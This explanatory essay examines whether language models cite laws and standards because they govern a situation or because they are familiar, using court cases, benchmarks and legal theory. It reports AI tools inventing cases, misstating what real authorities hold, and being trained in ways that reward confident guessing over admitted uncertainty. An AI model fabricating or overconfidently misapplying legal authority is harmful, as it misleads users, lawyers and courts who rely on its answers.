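# Do language models cite laws and standards because they apply or because they are common?

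## How a language model comes to cite a law

People now use large language models, which are programs that generate text, to answer legal questions, draft contracts and write court papers. When a user asks how long a company may keep customer records, a model will often cite an authority for its answer, such as a statute, regulation, court decision, technical standard or professional guideline. That authority may be real and well known but not apply to the user's situation.

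In an Australian workers compensation appeal, Sentinel, an employer in dispute with an insurer, relied on submissions that someone had prepared with generative AI without disclosing it. The submissions cited section 13 of the Insurance Contracts Act 1984, which adds a duty of utmost good faith to insurance contracts. The Act is Australia's general federal statute on such contracts, but as the law firm Carter Newell points out in *The Chatbot Made Me Do It*, it does not apply to workers compensation insurance. The submissions also cited another provision as giving Sentinel standing to appeal, but that provision deals with the admissibility of statements by injured workers.

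The applicability explanation for the section 13 citation is that the model responded to the facts (an Australian insurer, a policy, a dispute) but got the kind of policy wrong. The familiarity explanation is that section 13 comes up so often in Australian writing on insurance that almost any question about an insurance dispute would have led the model to cite it. One way to test these explanations is to state plainly that the policy covers workers compensation, which should change the answer if the model is responding to the facts but not if it cites section 13 out of familiarity. Sentinel's submissions can't show which explanation is right, because they contain only one citation made on one set of facts.

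Here, a law or standard *applies* when the facts meet its conditions of place, persons, subject and date. It *governs* when it applies and no more specific, higher or later rule displaces it.

### Kinds of authority

Legislatures enact statutes, and ministers and agencies make regulations under powers that statutes give them. In the European Union, however, a "Regulation" is a law that the EU's institutions adopt under its founding treaties and that applies directly in every member state. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is one.

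A court decision resolves a dispute between particular parties. Later courts rely on its holding, which is the ruling on a point of law that the court needed to reach its result. Other remarks in the opinion may be influential, but they are not part of the holding. American judges often summarise a holding in parentheses after the citation. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), a study of how models behave when no suitable authority is available, gives the example of a case "holding that consideration exists where a customer must visit the store". Consideration is what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise.

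Technical standards usually come from private or semi-public bodies, such as the National Fire Protection Association in the United States, and generally have no legal force until a statute, regulation or contract adopts them. Professional and government guidelines are often even less binding. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about AI rules in many countries, classes Japan's AI governance guidelines as "soft law".

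Lawyers also distinguish binding authority, which a court must follow, from persuasive authority, which it may follow if the reasoning convinces it. A higher court's decision binds the courts below it in the same system, while a decision from another state or country can only persuade them. In a chatbot's answer, binding and persuasive authority look identical, and so do domestic and foreign rules. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for information-seeking questions, therefore includes a criterion that penalises answers that treat American agencies or standards as the norm when the question names no country, unless the answer prominently says they are American.

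### How a model writes a citation

A model that answers from training alone does not look anything up. It writes a citation the way it writes everything else, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If q is the user's question and c is a citation consisting of the tokens c1 to cn, the chance that the model writes exactly that citation is

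P(c | q) = P(c1 | q) × P(c2 | q, c1) × … × P(cn | q, c1, …, cn−1)

These probabilities come first from pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. An authority that appears in ten thousand documents leads to far more of these adjustments than one that appears in three, so training frequency, the number of times an authority appears in that text, can influence the answer. But the question q also appears in every term of the formula, and pretraining on legal text ties particular facts to particular laws. The mechanism therefore allows both explanations, and only experiments can show how much each contributes.

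In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), three models named the correct article of the GDPR on 94% to 100% of direct questions, but the correct article of Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law on 6.5% to 40%. The gap seems to reflect the models' greater familiarity with the GDPR, which is probably more common in training text, though these figures don't measure how often either law appears there.

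The form of a citation is also easy to imitate. "Mata v. Avianca, Inc., 678 F. Supp. 3d 443" consists of two party names, a volume number, the abbreviation of a series of law reports (the Federal Supplement, third series) and a page number. British case citations follow their own rigid pattern, which News on the Block's *Can I use ChatGPT (or any other AI) to represent me* describes as very learnable. A model that has learned the pattern can fill each slot with something plausible, and no step in generation checks whether the volume contains such a case.

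After pretraining, developers train the model further by showing it sample answers, using human or automated ratings of its replies, and rewarding it for solving tasks with checkable results. This turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions. It can make the answers more careful, but it can also reward confident guesses. Demir summarises work by Kalai and colleagues, who trace hallucinations partly to scoring, because a model that always guesses gets a higher score for accuracy than one that expresses uncertainty.

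Suppose a model's best candidate is the right authority with probability p, and otherwise none of the available authorities is right. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, naming the candidate scores p points on average and admitting doubt scores zero, so the model should name it even when p is 5%. Demir instead penalizes a wrong citation k times as heavily as sending a good citation to a person for an unnecessary check. The average penalty is then k(1 − p) for citing and p for holding back, so the model should cite only when p exceeds k/(k + 1). If k is 10, it should be about 91% sure before it cites anything. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of k for legal research and uses 10 as an illustrative value, but almost any lawyer would put k well above zero.

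The process described so far is closed-book answering, in which the model relies only on its training. With retrieval, software first searches a collection of documents, selects passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model still writes token by token, but each token's probability now also depends on those passages. For example, Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a connector that lets AI assistants search its database of court records.

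Retrieval makes it harder to tell where an answer came from. When the developers of the system in *Navigating Global AI Regulation* asked it what Article 17 of the GDPR provides, the software retrieved only sentence fragments of the article. The model still correctly identified the right to erasure and explained three of the conditions for it: the data are no longer necessary, the person withdraws consent, or the person objects to the processing. The answer scored 0.96 for relevance but only 0.5 for faithfulness, which measures how well the retrieved text supports the answer. The model plausibly filled the gaps from its training, which would be easy with such a famous article. Retrieval also doesn't eliminate errors. In a preregistered test that Demir cites, commercial legal research tools still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

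### Hallucination and the invented case

*Hallucination* is the usual term for model output that is presented as fact but is false or baseless. In law the word became famous through *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a federal court in Manhattan. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their opposition to a motion to dismiss, and cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and filed purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Other courts now cite his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" as persuasive authority, including appeals courts, which a trial judge's decision cannot bind.

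An invented case is the easiest error to expose, because anyone can search for the citation and find nothing. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, sorts the other errors by what it takes to catch them. Someone has to read a real case to see that it does not support the point. A citator, a service that tracks the later history of cases, shows whether a higher court has since overturned a decision. Catching a weak argument, such as a needless concession, takes a lawyer who knows the client.

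Sentinel's section 13 fits none of these categories well. The section exists and is in force, and a reader would find the mistake only by comparing the scope of the whole Act with the kind of policy in dispute. "Hallucination" may not even be the right word, since a model could describe section 13 perfectly and still be wrong to cite it here.

### What the count of court cases can show

The fullest record of these failures is a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began in 2025. In October 2026 it listed 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from that year, according to Demir. In 933 matters, about 42%, a party had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. A matter can fall into more than one category. The entry for *Mata*, the standard example of invention, records ten instances of fabricated case law and seven of misrepresented case law. *Meet the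 researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported that the total had reached 2,334 matters by 23 November.

Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches, and automated extraction and tagging. *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough, although Charlotin uses judgment to include some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed.

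Because of that rule, the database is good evidence that an error occurs but poor evidence of how often. A case enters only if someone noticed the error, a judge wrote about it and Charlotin learned of the decision. American cases are easier to find because American court records are more accessible. Nobody knows how many filings relied on AI, so the error rate can't be calculated from the total. The rule also favours crude mistakes. Any opponent who looks up a nonexistent case can discover the error, but both the opponent and the judge may overlook a familiar statute that does not quite apply, which keeps that error out of the database.

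Trends are just as hard to interpret. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits the decline largely to better models and tools, and does not regard the overall number as high. But Demir cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models, up to GPT-5.1, in which citation hallucination rates did not consistently fall. Cases could still decline if lawyers are checking more. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a smaller collection that reached 100 entries in October 2026, including suspected and disputed incidents. People without lawyers account for 64% of the entries, but Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that the figures do not show how error rates compare between groups.

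The figure of 933 concerns whether the text of an authority supports the claim. It does not separate out authorities that failed to apply or show how often an authority appeared in the training data, so it is even more limited as evidence of whether models cite laws because they apply or because they are familiar.

### A real case and a false proposition

In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 after finding that she had used AI to draft much or all of a reply brief, had not checked it and had not been forthcoming when questioned (Fifth Circuit, 2026). *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) notes the court's observation that AI errors in legal filings now often take the form of false quotations or false statements of law rather than pure invention.

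*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware Court of Chancery case about advancement (the payment of legal costs before a dispute is over), is an example of such an error. In January 2026 the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer acknowledged that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations. He filed a corrected brief that removed quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, and he later insisted that the authorities "are real" and supported his arguments.

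The corrected brief still cited at least one real case that did not support the point it was cited for. It cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a 2002 decision of the same court, to show that Delaware courts recognise that fiduciaries nearly always have a financial stake aligned with the entity they serve. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, an order of 1 July, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found that this concept "is absent from *Perconti*", which concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit. She treated hallucinated propositions as seriously as hallucinated cases. Under the court's Rule 11, anyone who files a brief certifies that its legal contentions "are warranted by existing law", and in Will's view a hallucinated proposition raises an inference that the filer broke that rule.

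Will ordered the lawyer and the firm to explain themselves. In November the court fined the lawyer $2,500 and did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search product, to help draft and condense arguments. Access to search evidently did not prevent the error.

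*Perconti* is also a reason not to assume that familiarity explains every case in which a model misuses a real authority. The decision is not an obvious landmark, and it came from the right court in the right state. It shares its subject matter with the false proposition, since both concern people who run companies and their personal financial interests. That kind of resemblance can lead a model to cite the wrong authority even when the authority is not especially common.

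## What it takes for a law or standard to govern a situation

*Perconti* and section 13 of the Insurance Contracts Act are both real, but both were cited wrongly, for different reasons. *Perconti* does not support the lawyer's claim in *Leiske v. Kidd*. Section 13 imposes the duty that Sentinel's submissions relied on, but it does not cover Sentinel's policy. A score that marks every citation as either correct or incorrect does not distinguish these two mistakes.

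### Five questions about one citation

A single score for a citation can combine five questions: whether the cited law or standard exists, is on topic, supports the claim, applies to the facts, and governs them.

*Legal Hallucination* benchmarks systems for verifying legal citations. The best agent reliably detected nonexistent cases but struggled with citations that misquoted a case or misrepresented its content.

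A law or standard on the same topic as a situation does not necessarily govern it. One test in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) starts with a paragraph from a court opinion and the case it cites. The researchers replace that citation with a second authority that the cited case criticises or distinguishes (a court distinguishes a precedent by explaining why it does not apply, for example because the facts differ). The second authority is legally related to the subject, but the paragraph made no claim about that authority.

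An answer can also describe the law correctly but cite a source that does not support it. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) calls such answers "misgrounded".

Legal theory has precise terms for the last two questions. According to Hage, Waltermann and Arosemena (2020), in *Exceptions in International Law*, a rule is applicable to a case if the rule exists, the case falls within its territorial, temporal and personal scope, and the facts satisfy its ordinary conditions. Limits on scope often do not appear in the rule itself. For example, a state's criminal laws typically cover only events on its own territory, even when an offence's definition doesn't say so. An applicable rule is normally applied, and Hage and colleagues define an exception as a case in which it is not. A rule therefore governs a case when it is applicable and there is no exception.

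A statute can seem to cover a situation without governing it, as two American tax statutes show. The general statute on tax refund suits could be read to give people up to four years to challenge a wrongful levy (a seizure of property for someone else's tax debt). A more specific statute gives them nine months. In 2007 the Supreme Court found that it could not reconcile the two periods, as Killion notes in *Understanding Federal Legislation* (2021), and held people to the nine months.

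| Citation | Exists | On topic | Supports the claim | Applies | Governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Varghese*, in *Mata v. Avianca* | No | – | – | – | – |
| *Perconti*, in *Leiske v. Kidd* | Yes | Yes | No | – | – |
| Section 13, in Sentinel's appeal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| General refund statute, for a wrongful levy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if read broadly | No |

Models that cite familiar laws and models that cite laws that fit the facts should both do well on the first two questions, whether the law exists and whether it is on topic. Famous laws exist, and the subject of a question is usually enough to lead a model to cite one on that subject. The two kinds of model should differ only on whether the law applies and governs, so a benchmark that tests only existence and topic cannot distinguish them.

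### Warrant as a relation between three things

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should treat legal hallucination as a failure of warrant. They define warrant as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a and a legal context k. The context records the jurisdiction, the court, the date of the analysis, the stage of the proceedings, the type of user, the collection of sources, and the way the local legal system ranks different kinds of source. The relation holds when five conditions are all met:

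- the source exists;
- it supports the claim;
- it applies in the recorded context;
- it is current on the date of the analysis;
- it has the status that the system gives it, such as binding or merely persuasive.

Because k is part of the relation, the same sentence with the same citation can be warranted for one user and unwarranted for another.

The framework has no separate condition for governing, so a displaced rule counts as one that fails to apply or to support the answer. Distinguishing between applying and governing is still useful when checking a citation. A reader can tell whether a rule applies from the facts, the rule and the provisions that set its scope, but needs to know about any competing rule to tell whether it governs.

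Only consequential claims need a warrant, meaning claims whose truth or falsity would plausibly change what the user does, such as when to file or whether to get a lawyer. Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways an answer can fail. It may cite a source that doesn't exist, doesn't support the claim, or has less authority than the answer gives it, as when a dissent is presented as controlling law. It may use law from the wrong place, the wrong date or the wrong stage of a case. It may also accept a false premise in the question, or give confident advice when authority is missing or conflicting or when the system lacks the facts.

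Annotators also give each claim and its authority one of seven support labels. Support is *direct* if the source states the claim and the facts meet its conditions, *inferential* if the claim follows through a definition, cross-reference or exception, and *partial* if the source supports only a narrower claim. The label is *contradiction* if the source refutes the claim, and *no address* if it discusses the topic without settling the point. A source is *out of scope* if its place, date, status or procedural setting makes it inapplicable. A question is *unsettled* if valid sources conflict or no controlling source answers it.

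A separate label records whether the system should answer, narrow the claim, ask for facts, warn, abstain or correct the user. Without this label, a system could get a perfect score by refusing every question.

To summarise errors, Taranukhin and Shwartz weight each claim by the harm it could do:

weighted error = (sum of the weights of the unsupported, overbroad or out-of-scope claims) / (sum of the weights of all consequential claims)

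Suppose an answer makes three claims, and a test's designers give the claim about a deadline a weight of 5 and the two minor claims a weight of 1 each. If only the deadline is wrong, the weighted error is 5/7, or about 71%, compared with 1/3, or about 33%, if all claims had equal weight.

### The appeal deadline

The main example is a person who lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs. The court entered judgment on 1 May 2026, and the person asks whether they have 30 days to file a notice of appeal. A plausible answer is yes, under Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure.

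That rule is real and covers this kind of deadline. The Fourth Circuit's *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026) gives parties in civil cases 30 days from the entry of judgment to appeal, except as provided in Rule 4(a)(1)(B) and two other provisions. Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives every party 60 days if one of them is the United States, a federal agency, or a federal officer or employee sued over official duties. The Department of Veterans Affairs is a federal agency, so the person has 60 days.

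Thirty days from 1 May is Sunday 31 May, which moves the deadline to Monday 1 June. Sixty days is Tuesday 30 June. Someone who got the 30-day answer and asked for help on 10 June would think it was too late to appeal when 20 days remained. Assuming too long a deadline can end a case. In a decision on FindLaw, an appellant had 60 days but filed 70 days after the order, and the court dismissed the appeal because it had no jurisdiction over a late one.

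The 30-day rule does not govern here, and the better reading is that it does not apply at all, because its own wording excludes cases under 4(a)(1)(B). Without that wording, the rule would apply to every civil case, and the more specific 60-day rule would displace it in cases under 4(a)(1)(B). Hage and colleagues distinguish an unmet condition from an exception by who bears the burden of proof. A party who relies on a rule has to prove that its conditions are met, while the other side has to prove an exception.

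The 60-day deadline can change too. If a party made a timely motion for a new trial or to amend the judgment, the time to appeal runs from the order that disposes of the last such motion. The trial court can also extend the deadline for excusable neglect or good cause.

If the department were a private company, the 30-day answer would be right. The two questions form a matched pair, alike except for one fact that changes which authority governs. A model that always answers 30 days gets one of them right, and only comparing its two answers shows that it ignored who the other party was. The same model could score very well on an ordinary sample of questions, because 30 days is the period for most civil actions, as Congress found in the *Appeal Time Clarification Act of 2011*.

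### What the pilot tested

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried out their labels on six prompts. Two are the appeal questions, one against the department and one against a private company. The third is why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, when in fact she joined the majority. The fourth is whether the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* still controls abortion restrictions in 2026, although the Supreme Court has overruled *Casey*. The fifth is whether missing a bankruptcy appeal deadline deprives the court of jurisdiction. The last is how long a tenant with no heating has to file a claim, and the prompt omits where the tenant lives.

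For each prompt they wrote three answers by hand. One states a default rule, one refuses, and one gives only what the law supports and names the conditions. The 18 outputs yielded 42 claim-authority pairs. The pilot therefore tests the labels and no deployed model. Counted by output, the published labels give these numbers of passes:

| Measure | Default rule (6) | Refusal (6) | Narrowed answer (6) | Total (18) |
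|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source exists | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| On topic | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Full sentence-level support | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Warrant | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Suitable response | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |

The scores for existence and topic are perfect because Taranukhin and Shwartz deliberately made those tests easy to pass. Two of the default answers, on Justice Ginsburg and on the tenant's deadline, name no source, so they passed the existence test only because they did not invent one.

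The pilot does not show that checking warrant catches more errors than a strict check of support, because full sentence-level support and warrant agree on all 18 outputs in the table. They would differ only if an evaluator counted partial support as a pass, in which case the default answers on the department, *Casey* and bankruptcy would pass for support but not for warrant. The pilot is still good evidence that checks of existence and topic miss important errors.

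Taranukhin and Shwartz acknowledge the pilot's limits and propose a follow-up with 20 to 50 prompts and answers from several public systems. They expect checking for warrant to reveal the most new errors in attribution, authority status, procedural stage and the choice of response. Their case would be weaker if it rarely changed the results of existing benchmarks such as LegalHalBench and CitaLaw, which cover parts of warrant. A first release of 250 prompts would take an estimated 125 to 250 expert hours. Neither the pilot nor the proposed follow-up measures training frequency, so even if a model failed every default case, that would not show that familiarity was the cause.

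### How one rule displaces another

Suppose one rule forbids drivers from stopping in front of military bases and another requires them to stop at red lights. At a red light in front of a base, a driver cannot obey both. *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?* uses this example to introduce the principles that lawyers apply to such conflicts. A specific rule overrides a general one (*lex specialis*), a higher rule overrides a lower one (*lex superior*), and a later rule overrides an earlier one (*lex posterior*).

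A specific rule has priority over a general one because it often takes better account of the circumstances, according to the International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006). The general rule normally stays in force and covers whatever the specific one leaves out. Checking only whether a cited general rule is still law will therefore not show that a specific rule has displaced it.

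A higher law can limit a lower one in two ways. If a local council has no power to contradict national legislation, a local rule that does so is invalid from the start, and nobody has to decide which rule prevails. American federal and state laws on the same subject, by contrast, are often both in force. A federal statute may say that it displaces state law on a subject. If it doesn't, Killion explains, courts presume that Congress left state law in place, and then ask, among other things, whether anyone could comply with both. So the state statute may still be the right one to cite even when a well-known federal statute covers the same subject.

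The preference for later law is limited. American courts try to give effect to both the earlier and the later statute, and treat the earlier one as repealed by implication only when the two irreconcilably conflict, or when the later one covers the whole subject and Congress clearly meant it as a substitute.

The principles can also conflict. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a 1934 hiring preference for Native Americans in the Bureau of Indian Affairs, although Congress had banned racial discrimination in federal employment in 1972. The older statute was more specific and remained in force. The International Law Commission says that in international law, whether the more specific or the later rule prevails depends on context. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* also says that specific language only "ordinarily" prevails over general language.

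Legislatures can change the order of priority. Some statutes provide that a later statute overrides them only if it says so expressly. Such an earlier statute can prevail over one that is both later and more specific, as Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out. Transitional rules may also keep earlier law in force for earlier events. When China's Civil Code took effect, earlier law generally continued to govern disputes arising from earlier events. But *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) includes a rule under which the Code governs later performance of a contract made before the Code took effect. Under international law, states cannot use a special treaty to escape a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*), which is a norm that allows no exception.

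A rule may fail to govern a case it covers, even when no other rule conflicts with it. Hage and colleagues borrow an example from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in which a station bans sleeping to keep people from spending the night there. An old woman waiting for a friend's delayed train dozes off. The ban covers her, but applying it would not serve its purpose, and a court might make an exception. The usual test for whether a rule governs is to check for a more specific, higher or later rule, which would miss this case.

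### When a standard is binding

Most technical standards are voluntary until a contract makes them binding on the parties who sign it, or a statute or regulation makes them binding on everyone it covers.

A statute can make a private standard binding. ASTM International, a private standards body, writes the American toy safety standard, ASTM F963. Congress made it a mandatory federal safety standard in section 106 of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, so manufacturers who sell toys in the United States must meet it. The standard covers toys for children under 14 but excludes products such as bicycles and playground equipment, so it does not apply to a bicycle even though it is legally binding.

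The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 26000 in 2010 as guidance on social responsibility. Its scope clause states that it is not meant for certification or for regulatory or contractual use. A company may follow it, but an answer that says the company "must comply with ISO 26000" wrongly presents the guidance as a requirement.

Some standards have legal consequences without being compulsory. Under much of EU product law, a product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, but the manufacturer can choose to show that it meets them in some other way.

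Citing the wrong edition of a standard is another source of error. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards for the internet as numbered documents called RFCs. A new RFC may replace an old one completely, or it may update part of the old one and leave it in force. These relations are easy to confuse, and Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) use the RFC index to separate them in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* Their test also changes the date in the question, because citing a replaced RFC is correct if the question is about a time before its replacement existed.

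When a law adopts a standard, the publisher's latest edition may not be the binding one. When ASTM revises its toy standard, it notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and the revision normally becomes mandatory 180 days later unless the Commission rejects it. Until then the older edition governs, so checking only for the newest edition would give the wrong answer.

### Hard cases

Sometimes two laws apply and neither displaces the other. The juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola under the Lanham Act over the label of a juice blend. Coca-Cola argued that the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which regulates labels, ruled out the claim. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the two statutes complement each other, since the Lanham Act protects commercial interests against unfair competition and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act protects public health. Both statutes governed the label,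 so a benchmark with only one of them in its answer key would mark a correct citation of the other as wrong.

A single question can also require two laws. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that a human rights treaty's ban on arbitrarily taking life still applies in wartime, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. An answer about a wartime killing that cites only the treaty cites a law that applies, but omits the one needed to decide whether the killing was arbitrary.

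Unsettled law is harder because the parties may be disputing which rule governs. Even the 60-day appeal period has produced such a case. A defendant in the Fifth Circuit appealed in one of several consolidated lawsuits, and the federal government was a party only to another. The court first dismissed the appeal as late. On reconsideration, it held that the 60-day period applies whenever the government was a party to any of the consolidated suits, as Justia's *United States v. Conner* (2018) reports. The opinion in *United States v. Ronald Conner* concludes that a 1999 precedent, *Brumfield*, could not survive the 2011 amendments to the rule and the statute behind it. Between 2011 and 2018, a litigant in that circuit could have found a precedent supporting one deadline and amended text supporting another.

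When authorities conflict, a warranted answer reports the conflict and, if they set different deadlines, recommends meeting the earlier one. Taranukhin and Shwartz answer the possible objection that law is too contested to label reliably. They say that annotators should record their disagreement, and that a model should gain credit for identifying a conflict and lose credit for presenting one side as settled. That seems right for evaluating answers, but unsettled questions are poor tests of whether a model cites an authority because it is familiar, since citing the more famous of two defensible authorities is not an error.

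Whether a cited authority has to govern the situation depends on the claim it is cited for. A claim about what local law requires needs an authority that governs there, but a claim that a court elsewhere found an argument persuasive needs only an accurate account of what that court decided. For example, a California court order does not apply to a housing dispute in British Columbia, and Taranukhin and Shwartz label it out of scope if an answer presents it as controlling law there. An advocate may still openly argue that a British Columbia court should follow the Californian reasoning. On Taranukhin and Shwartz's account, such a good-faith argument can be warranted, even if it loses, provided that it states current law accurately, presents the proposed change as an argument and discloses contrary authority. Similarly, when the US Supreme Court abolished the death penalty for crimes committed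 under the age of 18 in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), it cited foreign law as support for its conclusion but said that foreign opinion did not control the outcome.

Foreign law can also govern a dispute. Many countries have rules for deciding which country's law applies to a question, and these rules may require a court to use another country's law to decide whether a couple has divorced. In that case, a model that cited the local divorce statute because the dispute was in a local court would be citing the wrong law.

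## What it means to cite a law because it is common

The 30-day deadline for federal civil appeals is common in three ways. It is the right answer to most questions about such appeals, courts and lawyers probably cite it more often than the 60-day deadline for cases involving the federal government, and it probably appears more often in the text that models train on. Any of these could lead a model to wrongly give the 30-day deadline to someone who sued the Department of Veterans Affairs. The first is a better reason than the other two, because knowing which rule is usually right helps when a question leaves out the facts that would settle it. The number of times a rule appears in print is only a rough guide to how often it is right.

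### Three ways to measure how common a law is

Training frequency is the hardest to measure. Most developers of leading models do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot count how often a law or standard appears in it. Counting is difficult even with the text, because writers refer to the same authority in many ways. For *Context-Aware Legal Citation Recommendation using Deep Learning* (2021), Huang, Low and colleagues extracted about 5 million citations from decisions on American veterans' benefits and found roughly 97,000 different strings. They merged citations to different pages of the same case, split citations that covered several subsections and set aside entries that occurred fewer than 20 times, which left 4,287 entries. Their count omits short forms such as "id.", which refers back to an earlier citation. It would also miss a news article that describes a law without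 citing it.

Researchers often use prominence, meaning how central an authority is in the network of legal citations, as a proxy for how common it is. Enough court opinions are public to measure it. The simplest measure is the number of later documents that cite the authority. PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web pages, gives more weight to citations from documents that are themselves heavily cited. Betweenness centrality measures how often an authority lies on the shortest chain of citations between two others. An authority can score high on one measure and low on another, so researchers have to state which one they used.

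The base rate of an authority is how often it is the right one to cite across all questions of a given kind, before considering the facts of any particular question. Estimating it requires a sample of real questions with correct answers, and court records are the usual substitute. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *LexRel* that contract and tort disputes make up the majority of cases in Chinese civil courts. Of the 324,309 veterans' appeals that Huang and colleagues used, 12% were about whether a bodily injury was connected to military service, and 0.9% about a higher disability rating for nerve damage. These figures cover disputes that people pursued, but chatbot users ask many questions that never reach a court or tribunal.

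The three measures tend to rise together. Courts often cite a law that governs many disputes, and their opinions end up in training text, along with articles and web pages about them. Lawyers also find authorities by reading earlier opinions, so a decision that courts have already cited often gains more citations. This pattern, which researchers who study science call the Matthew effect, can make an authority more prominent than its base rate would justify.

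A commonly cited law may not be the one that applies. Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023), in *Prototype-Based Interpretability for Legal Citation Prediction*, began with the 100 provisions of the United States Code that American courts cited most. They showed three legal experts four sample cases and asked how relevant the cited provision was to each, on a scale from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 3. The average was 1.5. The experts explained that many of the most cited provisions are procedural, such as those on legal fees, and have little to do with the argument a court is deciding. A provision on fees would be the wrong answer to almost any question about someone's rights, however often courts cite it. Similarly, the overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* appears throughout decades of legal writing but is almost never the right authority for a question about current abortion law.

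### Knowing a law and choosing it

How often a law appears in training data can affect what a model knows about it and which law the model cites when it knows several. Either effect can lead the model to cite a familiar law when an obscure one applies, but the remedies differ. A model that never learned the obscure law needs a source to read, while one that knows both laws needs to pay more attention to the facts of the case.

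Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured how a model's knowledge of scientific papers varies with how often they are cited. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 to recommend five recent papers on each of 20 computing topics and checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper. Among the references to real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of citation count (correlation 0.75), and above about 1,250 citations the model could reproduce a reference almost word for word. Citation count is a proxy for training frequency, which Niimi could not observe.

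The model got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than it needed for journals and co-authors. Its accuracy on the year of publication was unrelated to citation count. Niimi suggests that the model fills in a year from the period when research on the topic was most active, rather than recalling the actual one. If the same holds for statutes, a model could give the name and main rule of a famous act correctly but be unreliable on its scope clause or the date it took effect, which determine whether the act applies. Results from references to computing papers can't establish this, but they are a reason to test models on scope and dates separately from the rule.

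To isolate the effect on choice, an experiment has to give the model everything it needs to know about each option. Jiangen He (2026) did this in *Who Gets Cited?* to test for gender bias. Each model received a manuscript's title and abstract, along with 20 to 48 papers from its actual reference list and their abstracts, and picked the ten most relevant. Only the listed papers' author names changed, and they were clearly male in some versions and clearly female in others. GPT-4o picked papers more often under male names when the list had more of one gender than the other, but none of the four models showed a significant preference when the numbers were equal. Because the same paper appeared under both kinds of name, its content cannot explain GPT-4o's preference. A legal version would give the model the text of two provisions and change only how famous they seem.

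Without such a control, the two effects are easy to confuse. If one of the models that did badly on Saudi data protection law cited the GDPR in a Saudi case, that would not show a bias toward the GDPR, because the model might not have learned the Saudi article well enough to cite it.

### When relying on base rates is rational

Suppose two laws could govern a type of question. Law A governs in 90% of cases and law B in the other 10%. Before reading the facts, the better answer is A. Now suppose the facts are five times as likely to come up in a B case as in an A case. The odds on B rise from 1 to 9 to 5 to 9, so the probability that B governs is 5/14, or about 36%. A is still the better answer, even though the facts are evidence for B. The facts have to be more than nine times as likely in a B case before B becomes the better answer. If they are a thousand times as likely, the odds on B are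 1,000 to 9, and the probability that B governs is about 99%.

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for combining a starting probability with new evidence. It is easiest to see how someone could get the combination wrong by writing the odds as logarithms, so that multiplying becomes adding, and giving each part a weight:

log [P(B | f) / P(A | f)] = α × log [P(B) / P(A)] + β × log [P(f | B) / P(f | A)]

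Here f stands for the facts, P(B) is the base rate of B, and P(f | B) is the probability of these facts if B governs. The weight on the base rate is α and the weight on the facts is β. Bayes' theorem sets both to 1. The economist David Grether used a model of this kind in 1980 to study how people update their beliefs. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments adapted for language models, fits the same formula to models' answers about which urn a ball came from.

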